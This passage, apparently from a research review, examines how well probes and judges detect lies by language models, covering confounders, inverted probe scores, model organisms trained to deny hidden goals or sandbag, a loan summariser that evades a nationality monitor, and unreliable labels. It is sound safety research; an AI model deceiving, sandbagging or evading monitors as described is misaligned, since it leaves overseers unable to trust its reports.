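| True and false facts in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
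| DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On Llama, nearly every earlier probe ranks the examples in the compliance test backwards. The one exception, built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", has an AUROC of 0.956 there but 0.000 on persona belief and 0.196 on the original persona data. Probes with such low scores may still respond to truth. The imaginary probe above does, and it would also get an AUROC of zero, because it gives more weight to disobedience than to falsehood.

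But the result depends on the model. On Gemma 4 31B, five of nine earlier probes (counting two versions of one) score above 0.5 on compliance, and the "Did you lie?" probe reaches 0.990. A probe's compliance score is also a poor predictor of whether it fails with personas. The DolusChat probe has the worst compliance score on Llama but the best score of any earlier probe when both answers follow the persona prompt. On Gemma 4, "Did you lie?" scores almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 when both answers follow the persona prompt. A rule about brackets and an instruction to stay in character seem to affect probes differently, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain.

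### Training on true answers that disobey

The new probe builds on an older method that uses true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, some of them negated. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions paired with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt contains an instruction to answer "No" to every question, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. A probe can't fit these examples by measuring obedience or likelihood, because the honest reply always disobeys the instruction and the model assigns it a probability below 1%.

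The perfect scores on the confounder tests are therefore unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data with those features in mind. The 0.976 under a shared persona prompt is better evidence, because the training data contain no personas. Part of that gain came from the simpler change of using activations at the marker that ends a reply instead of at the last word of a statement. This had already raised the older method from 0.607 to 0.898 on Llama. The disobedient answers made the larger difference on Gemma 4, where the version without them scored 0.215 and the new probe scored 0.988.

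The new probe does worst on fictional personas. For the wizard from Harry Potter's world, its AUROC on Gemma 3 is 0.693 with a shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models have read so much about such worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one. They also note that they tested only personas set by a system prompt, single-turn conversations, and models with up to 70 billion parameters. In practice, models tend to drift into a character over a long conversation. The AUROCs are also averages over personas, so they don't show whether one threshold would work for all of them.

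Whether a probe should flag a persona's falsehoods depends on the probe's purpose. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on AI deception, tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' published probes on falsehoods that are not meant to mislead. These included sarcasm, games in which only wrong answers count, characters such as a medieval peasant, and deceptive lines that the model only recited or translated. The probes often had high false-positive rates. However, no probe could do well on both these tests and von Klinski and colleagues' dataset, because flagging a medieval peasant's error counts as a false positive in the tests, but the dataset labels a medieval physician's error as a lie.

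### One tag in the prompt

Deleting a suspected cue is a quick way to look for shortcuts. One audit tested a probe meant to detect whether a model believes someone is monitoring it. The probe had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting a single tag from the prompt lowered this to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of the same length barely changed it.

This shows that a perfect AUROC can depend entirely on one tag, but it doesn't quite show that the probe ignored the model's beliefs. The tag also let the model infer that someone was watching, so deleting it removed the reason for the belief along with the cue. If the tag is the only difference between two prompts, every detector falls to an AUROC of 0.50 without it. A more informative test would describe the monitoring in other words, or keep the tag and state that it means nothing. A probe that detects the belief should respond to the new description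 but not to the tag labeled as meaningless.

### Detectors that recognise the model

The lies and truths in a dataset can also come from different models. One case involves sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, such as a model giving wrong answers in a test of dangerous skills to seem harmless. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text, so their detector doesn't need the activations of the model that wrote it.

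| Test | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive texts from a mix of models | 89% | 82% to 94% |
| Honest and deceptive texts from the same model | 2% | 0% to 8% |

The probes had learned to identify which model wrote a text. They also separated one model's honest answers from another's with high accuracy, a task on which a deception detector should perform at chance. The Mistral prompts in the harm benchmark create the same problem, but here it accounts for almost all of the probes' apparent success.

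Lin and colleagues found a related flaw in a method that uses a trusted model to rate how suspicious each answer looks. The ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness, so wrong answers tended to look suspicious whether or not the tested model was deliberately underperforming. The method would therefore flag a weak model that was answering as well as it could.

Their alternative, explained in *Same Question, Different Lies*, compares a model's answers across contexts. A model that doesn't know something is confused in much the same way however the question is worded, but a capable model feigning ignorance has to choose how to appear weak each time, and those choices may be inconsistent. Lin and colleagues report 67% recall at a 5% false-positive rate, which is evidence that sandbagging leaves some trace in the text, though the method misses a third of the cases.

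### When a probe ranks lies below truths

Some probes score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers several kinds of lies. One of its sets contains models' answers to whether they know how to do something hazardous, and the lies are false denials. A probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this set, so when an honest answer was paired with a lie, the honest answer got the higher deception score 88% of the time.

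In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) repeated the test with six kinds of probe on Mistral Small 3.1 24B. They trained the probes on benchmark-style examples and 1,000 examples from DolusChat. The middle column below shows results for logistic regression at the deeper of two layers. The last column shows results for a probe trained on half of the same test set, using activations after a follow-up question.

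| What the model lies about | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|
| What it is, such as human or AI | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

On the last set, nearly all the probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19, and logistic regression caught at most 1% of the lies at the usual threshold. More complex probes did no better overall. The six kinds of probe averaged AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.48 across the four sets, which is below chance.

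Moustafa and colleagues call this anti-transfer and infer that a model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge as the opposite of an ordinary fabrication. Differences in wording could also explain the result. When Al Zami and colleagues tested random directions on false denials from Llama 3.3 70B, 2.5% of the directions had AUROCs above 0.926. A random direction is as likely as its reverse, so about 2.5% should also fall below 0.074. If lies and honest answers differ enough in wording to produce such scores, a probe that doesn't detect lying could easily get 0.12. The agreement between the six kinds of probe adds little support for anti-transfer, because they were all trained on the same examples. The inversion also mostly disappears on Gemma 2 27B, where scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.54.

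For the same reason, the 0.95 in the last column doesn't prove that the activations contain a lie signal.

Inversions are common. EleutherAI ran five linear probes from the Aletheia's Quest contest on a wide range of deception datasets, and each inverted on at least one. On the easier validation set, the contest's "dyl" baseline, a "Did you lie?" probe, did fairly well for Qwen but had an AUROC of 0.491 for Nemotron and 0.338 for Gemma. EleutherAI's final entry used a linear probe only for tool-use transcripts in which the judge found no factual claims to check.

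An inverted probe still contains information, since reversing its scores turns an AUROC of 0.12 into 0.88. But reversing it to detect one kind of lie makes it fail on the others. On Mistral, the AUROC for lies about what the model is would drop from 0.84 to 0.16. Knowing whether to reverse the scores requires labelled examples of the lies in question, and anyone with those examples could train a better probe.

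### Why an inverted score doesn't mean hidden truth

Jayabahu shows that a gap in the training data can produce a score below chance, so such a score does not necessarily mean that a model has learned to conceal what it knows. In his experiment, the system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter from a code that changes every time, so no particular letter goes with the truth.

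Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In every one of them, the true bit is also the answer that the model is supposed to give. The data can't determine which of the two the probe learns. With rivals the two are opposites, so for the same probe

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for identifying the truth in conversations with rivals, and so 0.994 for identifying the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth. The model's activations still contained the true bit, but the first probe had learned something that usually coincides with it.

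Honest test data don't reveal the problem. Two probes were tested on Llama 3.1 8B under the same prompt, and both were perfect on allies. On the same rival conversations, however, the probe trained on conversations under that prompt scored 0.080, while the one trained on conversations under another prompt scored 0.986. Across 14 prompts, one fixed probe gave AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. Retraining the probe for each prompt widened the range to 0.080 to 1.000, which makes the prompt appear to have a large effect on the model.

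The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mixing the two kinds of conversation, because the probe trained on both also had twice as many examples. The prompt states the bit, so a probe might only find a stored copy of it. When an instructed model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which argues against simple copying. But none of the models in that version lied reliably. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying also has no rival conversations to train on. Jayabahu claims only that a score below chance is not enough to show that a model has hidden or lost the truth, and doesn't claim that this problem caused the inversions in other studies.

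### From prompted lies to other lies

A probe that tracks the prompt should do worse when the prompt doesn't tell the model to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) checked this for a detector trained on DolusChat. The detector had AUROCs of 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B. It separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but it barely separated lies that models told without an instruction to deceive. The gap remained when the researchers compared each lie only with the truthful reply to the same example.

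The overall AUROC hides this because it averages over all the lies. If 85% of the lies in a test come from instructions and the detector ranks all of them above the truthful replies, its overall AUROC will be 0.94 even if its AUROC on the other 15%, the spontaneous lies, is just 0.60. Developers most need to catch spontaneous lies, since they already know about the instructions in their own prompts.

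Training can also make a model lie without an instruction to do so. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, made 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each has a hidden behaviour and denies it when asked. One invents academic citations when answering questions about AI safety. Another believes the user is a woman and chooses feminine word forms in French translations, but says it has no information about the user's gender.

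The researchers compared four detectors on these models and on the original Qwen models prompted to lie. The "unrelated questions" detector uses a model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on instruction pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
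| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning as well as the answer, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. It had an advantage because the researchers kept only lies in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

The Apollo-style instruction-pair probe seems to have lost nearly all its performance, but part of the loss comes from its threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set on Alpaca. Its AUROC is 0.75, the same as the "Did you lie?" probe's, so its balanced accuracy would be at least 0.65 at the best threshold.

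Cooney and colleagues also gave ordinary models a system prompt that described the gender secret, so that they behaved like the trained ones. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions still had near-chance balanced accuracy, so training might not be the reason they fail on this kind of secret. The "Did you lie?" probe, however, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models. Its lower score on the trained models is therefore better evidence that training itself makes lies harder to detect, though the comparison covers only one of the behaviours.

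### Detection improves with model capability

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors of prompted lies on 31 open models with between 2 billion and about a trillion parameters. All four tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and balanced accuracy of 0.41 to 0.71. This suggests that earlier results were poor partly because the models tested were weak, and weak models may have no clear internal record of whether an answer is true.

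But this test has the flaw described at the start, because the prompt predicts the label. Each question appears once with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and once with one of 64 that encourage lying. A more capable model may represent its instructions more clearly, which would also help a probe. This can't fully explain the trend, because the judge that reads written reasoning also improved, and it was not given the system prompt. The researchers did not test whether detection of models trained to lie also improves with capability.

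The best single-layer detector on GLM 5.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Cooney and colleagues consider this too low for confident claims about what a model believes, although such a detector could still help an investigation that also uses other evidence.

### Familiar and unfamiliar types of lie

A whole language model fine-tuned to detect lies is far more flexible than a linear probe, but this approach had the same difficulty. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled answers from 12 settings that can lead models to lie, such as flattering a user, denying an ability or protecting an employer's reputation. They trained Gemma 3 models on half of the settings and tested them on the other half.

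The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types included in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely above what the same models achieved when simply asked. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

Detectors transferred better between settings that looked similar. A detector trained on models that denied being able to produce ASCII art or text worked well on models that deliberately played bad chess, since both involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. A developer who tests a detector only on the types of lie it was trained on would therefore expect a score of 0.95 but might get 0.70 on other types.

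Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a model may lack information about why it gave an answer. In one setting, a star marked one option, and models chose it but gave a plausible, unrelated reason. If the process that writes the explanation has no information about the star, training on the question "Did you lie?" cannot supply it. In support of this, models detected lies better when asked about another AI's transcript than about their own behaviour. The other two explanations are that some of the supposed lies were reflexes, and that playing a role changes what a model believes. These two cast doubt on the labels as well as the detectors.

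Larger models needed no fine-tuning. Qwen3 235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with only a prompt, consistent with the trend Cooney and colleagues found.

### Choosing a probe for a type of lie

If one detector can't cover every kind of lie, a developer could use several. Natarajan and colleagues studied how to choose them. They trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

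They take this as evidence that the probes detect the intent to deceive, since the results depend on the wording of the instruction and hardly at all on the subject of the facts. The results are equally consistent with the probes detecting the instruction rather than the intent. Either way, someone with limited time should experiment with the instructions before collecting more facts.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote a pair for each of 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion, concealment and lying under pressure. The table gives mean AUROCs over ten test sets.

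| How the probe was chosen | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 types for each test set | 0.797 |

The last row overstates the method's performance because it uses the test labels to pick the best of 16 probes each time. To see how much of the gain was luck, the researchers chose the best probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe was also the best on the second half in 45% of trials, compared with 6% expected by chance, so the differences between probes are at least partly real.

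A developer would have to choose a probe before seeing any labels. Natarajan and colleagues simulated this choice with artificial test sets, each containing one known type of deception. The probe meant for that type beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases. It was among the best three probes in 8 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Matching the probe to the type of deception therefore helps, but in half the cases at least three probes meant for other types did better.

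In one of their examples, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson and has to answer whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. When the model answers truthfully, the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, but the probe that uses a different instruction pair, about overt lies, does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe reacts to the spokesperson's failure to protect the company. Von Klinski and colleagues later measured this confusion between truth and obedience. On the test set with such cases, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, and the best pair, about lying under pressure, raised it to 0.697.

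### Broader training data

The opposite strategy is to train one probe on as many kinds of falsehood as possible. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, with equal numbers of each label and controls for length and number of messages. Many include a follow-up question about an earlier answer, such as whether it was accurate. Honest and deceptive first answers are each followed by both honest and deceptive replies, so a probe can't predict the label just by detecting an earlier lie.

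Their best-known test uses eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from the Institute's collection. A probe that combines several layers and many tokens had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with gender secrets, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately fails at mathematics. The 0.63 may not reflect a flaw in the probe, because the model might not have been aware of its habit when asked. The AUROC was 0.93 after an example of the habit appeared in the conversation.

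The design also addresses the confounders in this section. Within each model, the probe separates false denials of the model's own goal from honest denials of goals it doesn't have. Recognising the model can't explain this result, but recognising the subject of the question could. In another test, two models denied the same goal, which only one of them had, and the probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Recognising the model could explain that result, but recognising the subject couldn't, so neither confounder explains both results.

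The training data may not fully explain the probe's performance, because asking the models a well-chosen question worked about as well in this test, with no trained probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to confessing and denying. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

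The persona problem also remains. The eighth model promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. When the prompt described an enterprise customer, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When it described a free user, the model still denied the goal, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 and recall was 2% at a 2% false-positive rate. At that threshold, an investigator who questioned the model only as a free user would have missed nearly all of its false denials. The researchers suggest that the model's persona for free users "believes" it has no such goal.

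## When it is unclear which examples are lies

If the cloud-provider model's persona for free users believes that it has no such goal, then its denials to those users were not lies, and the probe was right not to flag them. The low recall would then come from errors in the labels. The same doubt applies to every deception probe's score, because the score measures agreement with labels, which depend on someone's judgment about which answers are lies.

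People can usually decide whether a request is harmful by checking it against a written policy, but they can't identify a lie from the text alone, because a lie is usually defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Labeling a model's statement as a lie therefore requires evidence of what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues require the model to hold the contrary belief in the same context as the statement, while some earlier work accepts a belief that the model shows in any context.

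In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. They set aside faults such as flattery because developers can measure those in a model's behaviour and train against them, whereas a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever it expects a test.

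### Reflex and strategy

A stick insect misleads predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Only the bluff is strategic, but a single observation often can't distinguish a bluff from a habit. For example, a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation.

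Smith and colleagues think a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably like the dog. They raise the same question about Anthropic's sleeper agents.

In a harder case, other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might have picked up a habit of harsher wording with no representation of the reason. Smith and colleagues expect the second, but say that only further experiments could tell. Until those are done, it is unclear whether a deception detector should flag the summaries.

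The distinction affects scores because the two kinds of behaviour may have little in common inside a model. A detector that caught every strategic lie could still miss the reflexes, which would lower its score on a test set containing both.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After an incident that the agent wants to keep quiet, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also narrated the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK's procedure would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues think it looks like fiction, which an author expects readers to know is invented.

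They also asked Gemini for the most likely job of each prompt's writer. It very often named AI safety researcher or machine-learning engineer for MASK prompts, but seldom did for prompts from real applications. This is only suggestive, since a model may not assess whether a scene is realistic unless asked to.

Following instructions can look like lying too. In an early version of a Liars' Bench test, the user says that the correct answer to a biology question will help build a weapon, and demands a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that discloses this is probably not trying to deceive anyone, though a small model might be trying to deceive and be unable to leave out the disclaimer.

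A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning and stopped only after strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini stopped when asked to drop the role-play. "I am Qwen" is false in both cases, but in the first the model may believe it. A labelling rule that compares each answer with the model's answer in its default role, such as von Klinski and colleagues' rule, counts both as lies.

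Smith and colleagues trace these difficulties to how people generally infer beliefs. An observer who knows what an animal wants can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a chatbot, the observer is also unsure what it wants, and nearly all of its actions are further statements.

### Models trained to deceive

Training a model organism to lie may not solve the problem, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence for most of them that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For three families, the makers had checked only that the unwanted behaviour occurred. One of those teams wrote that its models probably didn't think of themselves as sandbagging.

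This means that a probe could fail on these models because the models aren't lying, though it doesn't show that the beliefs are absent. Most of the makers wanted models for practising audits, where the behaviour is what matters.

The best evidence came from models trained to hold a secret belief about the user's gender, because such a belief should affect tasks that never ask about it, such as translating into French. But one earlier model that was supposed to believe the user was a woman assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations. Cooney and colleagues' own gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other. Even a perfect model organism would score below 100%, because the tasks made gender relevant without requiring the model to use it.

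Asking the model directly is less reliable. Llama 3.3 70B, the base of many of these organisms, answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?", although nobody had trained it to have one. It falsely said it had a hidden behaviour in 31 of its answers to 160 questions about four such behaviours. Two newer Qwen models did so once and four times.

### Targets that need less evidence

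One proposed remedy is to ignore motive and look for any statement the model believes to be false. These would include strategic lies, and examples are easier to produce. Smith and colleagues reply that this target still depends on what the model believes, so reflexes, fiction and changed beliefs cause similar problems.

For many plain factual statements, researchers can measure whether a model believes them by rephrasing the question, arguing against the model's answer and setting tasks that depend on it. A detector that worked on those statements would be useful even if nobody could say what a medieval physician played by Llama believes. Hard cases like that are a reason to leave some examples out of a test set, but they don't make all the others doubtful.

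Models censored in training give false answers that researchers don't have to stage. According to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have the knowledge. Cooney and colleagues' definition also requires the model to believe the truth while stating a falsehood, and occasional correct answers are weaker evidence of that.

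Agents that use tools leave a record of their actions, and a report that contradicts this record is false regardless of what the model believes. Smith and colleagues favour more work on such cases but warn that an agent might make a false report for many reasons.

They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally skilled players of a game that rewards lying should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector is supplying useful information. However, in Werewolf, where a few players secretly have the role of werewolf, a detector could succeed by recognising the role rather than lies, so the test should cover several games.

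Finally, detectors trained on simple lies might turn out to work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody could demonstrate it without trustworthy examples of strategic lies, and that a developer would want a demonstration before halting a deployment because of an alarm.

### How often a second look changes the label

To label their data, Hopkins and colleagues first recorded a model's answer to a neutral question and looked for a contradictory answer under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed these candidate lies with full information about the correct answers and the set-up. Harm Pressure, the biology test in Liars' Bench, is based on WMDP, a collection of questions on hazardous subjects. Cooney and colleagues checked both using a language model without the usual training to refuse.

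| Labels under review | Share changed or disputed |
|---|---|
| All of Hopkins and colleagues' candidates | about 25% |
| Their "self-sycophancy" cases | 46% |
| Harm Pressure answers from Llama 3.3 70B labelled as lies | 34% |
| Harm Pressure answers from Llama 3.3 70B labelled honest | 13% |
| WMDP's answer key | about 30% |

Self-sycophancy is a model's tendency to judge a message differently when the message appears to be its own. Labels for both sycophancy and self-sycophancy are unreliable because a hint in the prompt can change an uncertain model's answer at random, in either direction. A rule that counts every change towards the hint as a lie will mislabel half of these random changes as lies.

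In the Harm Pressure test, an answer counts as a lie if the model gives the keyed answer to neutral versions of the question but a different answer under pressure. If the key is wrong, the supposed lie can be the correct answer. Ambiguous questions probably make this problem worse, since a model's answers to them change easily. That would explain why the reviewer disputed more of the lies than of the honest answers.

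The reviewers also make mistakes. GPT-5 agreed with the one human annotator used by Hopkins and colleagues on about 82% of 65 examples, none of which involved self-sycophancy. The researchers write that they find it "difficult to trust even our best labels". Cooney and colleagues checked some of the disputed WMDP questions by hand and found a similar error rate. But when they checked a version of the Harm Pressure data that Anthropic researchers had made for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reviewing model marked only one label as wrong, and they judged that label correct. The same kind of test can therefore have far cleaner labels if it is made with care.

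Labels can also miss lies. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks a church's AI assistant whether the staff know of any rodents. The assistant admits that they do, then invents a pest-control company and claims that the animals stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK checks only what the assistant says about whether the staff know, so it labels the answer honest. Smith and colleagues found many such cases when they read the transcripts, and they usually agreed with a language model that had judged the whole conversation. But if that model's verdicts were used as the labels, the model would score 100% as a detector by definition.

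### Labels taken from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes shows whether the answer is a lie. One of Cooney and colleagues' gender models wrote that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then denied it. The researchers kept only lies like this one, which favours any detector that reads the reasoning.

Suppose a model lies 100 times and its written reasoning reveals 60 of the lies. A judge that reads the reasoning catches those 60, so its recall is 60%. If the researchers discard the other 40 for lack of evidence, the judge's measured recall rises to 100%. If they label the 40 honest instead, its measured recall is still 100%, and a better detector that catches all 100 lies appears to have 40 false positives. Smith and colleagues warn about the second case in particular, since future models may deceive without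 writing anything incriminating.

Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that some method can expose. Their reasoning labels are also weaker because they trained the models on written reasoning, which the models might have learned to recite, so they also tested for the belief in unfamiliar tasks.

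### What a few unnoticed lies do to the false-positive rate

Large error rates like those in the table are easy to worry about. For rare events, a much smaller one among the honest cases does more damage. Let m be the share of cases labelled honest that are really lies. If the detector treats them like other lies,

measured FPR = (1 − m) × true FPR + m × recall

With m at 0.5% and recall at 90%, the second term is 0.45%. The measured false-positive rate can't go below that, however good the detector is. The table shows what happens to precision when 0.1% of cases in use are lies:

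| True FPR | Measured FPR | True precision | Precision calculated from the measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.45% | 8% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.55% | 47% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 0.46% | 90% | 16% |
| 0% | 0.45% | 100% | 17% |

The wrong labels hardly affect the calculated precision when the true FPR is 1%, but at lower rates they hide nearly all further improvement. If a developer cut false alarms from one in 1,000 honest answers to one in 10,000, the calculated precision would rise only from 14% to 16%.

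Errors among the cases labelled as lies do less harm. If 34% of those cases were honest, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% FPR would have a measured recall of about 59%, and its calculated precision would fall from 47% to 37%, a smaller distortion than mislabelling 0.5% of the honest cases causes.

Unnoticed lies among the examples labelled honest also make a threshold too strict. If 0.5% of those examples are lies, a threshold that flags only 0.1% of them must miss at least four-fifths of the lies. If the labelled lies have similar scores, measured recall at 0.1% FPR can't exceed 20%.

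Labeling a whole sample of real traffic honest has a similar effect. The sample contains lies at the base rate p, so a detector that never raises a false alarm appears to have a precision of 1 / (2 − p), which is about 50% when p is small.

All this assumes that the detector catches the lies the labellers missed. If both rely on the same evidence, such as written reasoning, the detector misses them too. Those lies then don't raise the measured FPR, and the measured recall is too high.

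### Reading the top-scoring "false" alarms

The quickest way to find unnoticed lies is to read the cases labelled honest that the detector flags. If 50 of 10,000 cases labelled honest are lies, a detector with 90% recall and a true FPR of 0.1% flags 45 of the lies and about 10 honest answers. Someone who reads those 55 cases can correct 45 labels, while finding 45 lies by reading at random would take about 9,000 cases. Removing the 45 lies from the honest set lowers the measured FPR from 0.55% to 0.1%.

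Correcting only the labels of high-scoring examples marked honest biases the results in the detector's favour, because each correction removes a counted error. The reviewer should therefore also read the labelled lies with the lowest scores, and should decide without seeing the scores or the original labels. When comparing several detectors, the reviewer should take cases from the top of each detector's ranking, because otherwise the detector used to select the cases gains an unfair advantage.

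Reading an example won't always show what the model believed. The reviewer may have to ask the model the question again in neutral terms, or compare its claim with a record of its actions, and some cases will still be unclear. If 30 of the 55 turned out to be lies, 10 honest and 15 undecidable, the FPR would be about 0.10% if the undecidable cases were excluded and 0.25% if they were all counted as false alarms.

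## Baselines a detector should beat and figures its report should give

Even with reliable labels, a detector's score means little without a simpler method's score on the same data for comparison. Six baselines are worth running. Most of the later ones use more information than the earlier ones, so beating them rules out more explanations for a good score.

| Baseline | How to run it | What beating it rules out |
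|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Give every case the same label | The score comes from the mix of classes |
| Random flags | Flag as many cases as the detector does, at random | The flags are unrelated to the labels |
| Length or source alone | Predict the label from the number of tokens or the collection a case came from | Length or origin explains the whole score |
| Word counts | Train a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the text | Vocabulary explains the whole score |
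| Prompt without the response | Retrain the detector with the responses removed | The prompt explains the whole score |
| Plainly prompted language model | Show a general model the text and ask for a verdict | Special training or access to activations adds nothing |

A detector that beats a baseline may still get most of its score from the same shortcut. What the comparison measures is the margin.

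When positives are rare, flagging cases at random is less accurate than always answering "no". If 5% of cases are positive, flagging a random 5% is right 90.5% of the time, against 95% for always answering "no". But random flagging provides a baseline for precision, equal on average to the base rate. Always answering "no" can't provide one because it flags nothing. Suppose 1% of cases are positive and a detector flags 100 cases, five of them correctly. It is less accurate than always answering "no", but its precision is five times the random baseline. Flagging 100 cases at random would get five or more right less than once in 200 tries.

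### Baselines that see only part of the input

The later baselines have a precedent in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers built a large dataset called SNLI by reading photo captions and writing a hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a word-count classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer.

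Nobody can judge whether a sentence follows from a caption without seeing the caption, so the gain came from the workers' writing habits. They often wrote contradictions by adding words such as "nobody" or "never". Length was also a cue, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found that a classifier that saw only the hypothesis significantly beat the majority class on six of ten datasets, and proposed it as the stronger baseline.

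For harm classifiers, a prompt's source can reveal just as much about its label. Of the 17 collections in Fomin's main results, 11 are entirely malicious or entirely benign. A baseline that gives each prompt its collection's majority label would be right on about 90% of the 105,034 prompts, compared with 53% for always answering "benign".

Word-count classifiers came close to harm probes on familiar data, and they can also come close to probes for other behaviours. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A word-count classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes' AUROC on Gemma 3 12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B. Even the larger gap doesn't show that the probes detect something absent from the text, because a better text classifier, such as one that uses word order,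 might close it.

The baseline also needs a fair amount of training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. Any probe would have looked better against the 500-example baseline.

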